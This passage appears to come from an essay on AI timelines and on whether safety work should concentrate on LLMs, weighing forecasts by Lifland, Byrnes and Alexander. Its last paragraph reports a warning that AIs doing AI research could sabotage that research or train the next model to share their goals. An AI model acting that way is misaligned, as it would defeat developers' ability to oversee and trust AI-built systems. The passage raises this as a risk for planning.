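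Timing is part of the case for concentrating on LLMs. The forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Byrnes put the next paradigm 5 to 25 years after 2025. On those dates, LLMs would have years to reach superintelligence first or to invent their successor. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs stall, because he expects a replacement to continue from the point they had reached.

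Byrnes argues that enough people already plan for LLMs that reach superintelligence, though he doesn't want to discourage that planning. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Alexander's own rule gives a one-in-four chance of a major new paradigm within three to five years, which suggests that 5% is too small a share for other designs, unless preparing for them is far less productive than preparing for LLMs. It may well be, because nobody knows which design to prepare for.

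If LLMs invent the successor, the two kinds of work overlap. Lifland and colleagues warn in their August proposals that AIs doing AI research could eventually sabotage the research or train the next model to share their goals. Developers would need to know whether they could trust the LLMs before letting them design a system that humans understood even less.
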